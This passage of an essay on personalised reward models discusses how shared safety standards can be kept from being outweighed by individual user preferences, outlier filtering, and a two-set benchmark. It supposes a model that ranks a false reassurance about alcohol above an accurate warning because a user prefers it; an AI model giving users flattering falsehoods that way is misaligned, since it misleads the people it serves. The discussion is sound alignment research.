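The bounds also need to hold however strong a user's preference is. Suppose a shared reward gives 0 points to an accurate warning about alcohol and −3 to a false reassurance, and a user's personal reward adds 4 points to the reassurance. If the model adds the two rewards, the reassurance scores one point higher than the warning. To prevent this, the model could first remove every response that fails the shared standard, then use the personal reward only to rank the rest. Cai and colleagues suggest adding penalties during training to keep personal rewards within acceptable limits, but a strong enough preference could outweigh a penalty.

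Halpern and colleagues limit the set of reward functions. They keep it small partly to avoid the echo chambers that full personalization might create, and they prove that they can remove extreme outliers while limiting the loss in calibration. But an outlier is a function that disagrees with the population unusually often, which doesn't necessarily make it harmful. The rule could remove user 8, whose tastes may just be unusual, and keep a function that favours bomb-making instructions but is conventional on almost everything else. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines personal rewards with a collective decision. It learns a reward function for each annotator as a potential jury member, then applies "democratic filtering" and adapts the jury.

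Scoring a reward model under this compromise requires two sets of response pairs. In the first, users legitimately want different responses, and the ranking should follow each user. In the second, facts, safety or other people's interests determine the better response, and the ranking should stay the same even for users who want the wrong one. If the users in the first set have opposite preferences, a model that ignores preferences but has sound general judgment would score 50% on that set and 100% on the second. A model that gives all users whatever they want would score 100% on the first set but fail on the second whenever a user wanted the wrong response. A benchmark should report the two scores separately, because averaging them would hide these faults.

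Someone still has to decide which set each pair belongs to. This is easy for a pair about a drug interaction and much harder for one about a political argument. Two companies could reasonably classify the political pair differently, so the same reward model could pass one company's test and fail the other's.
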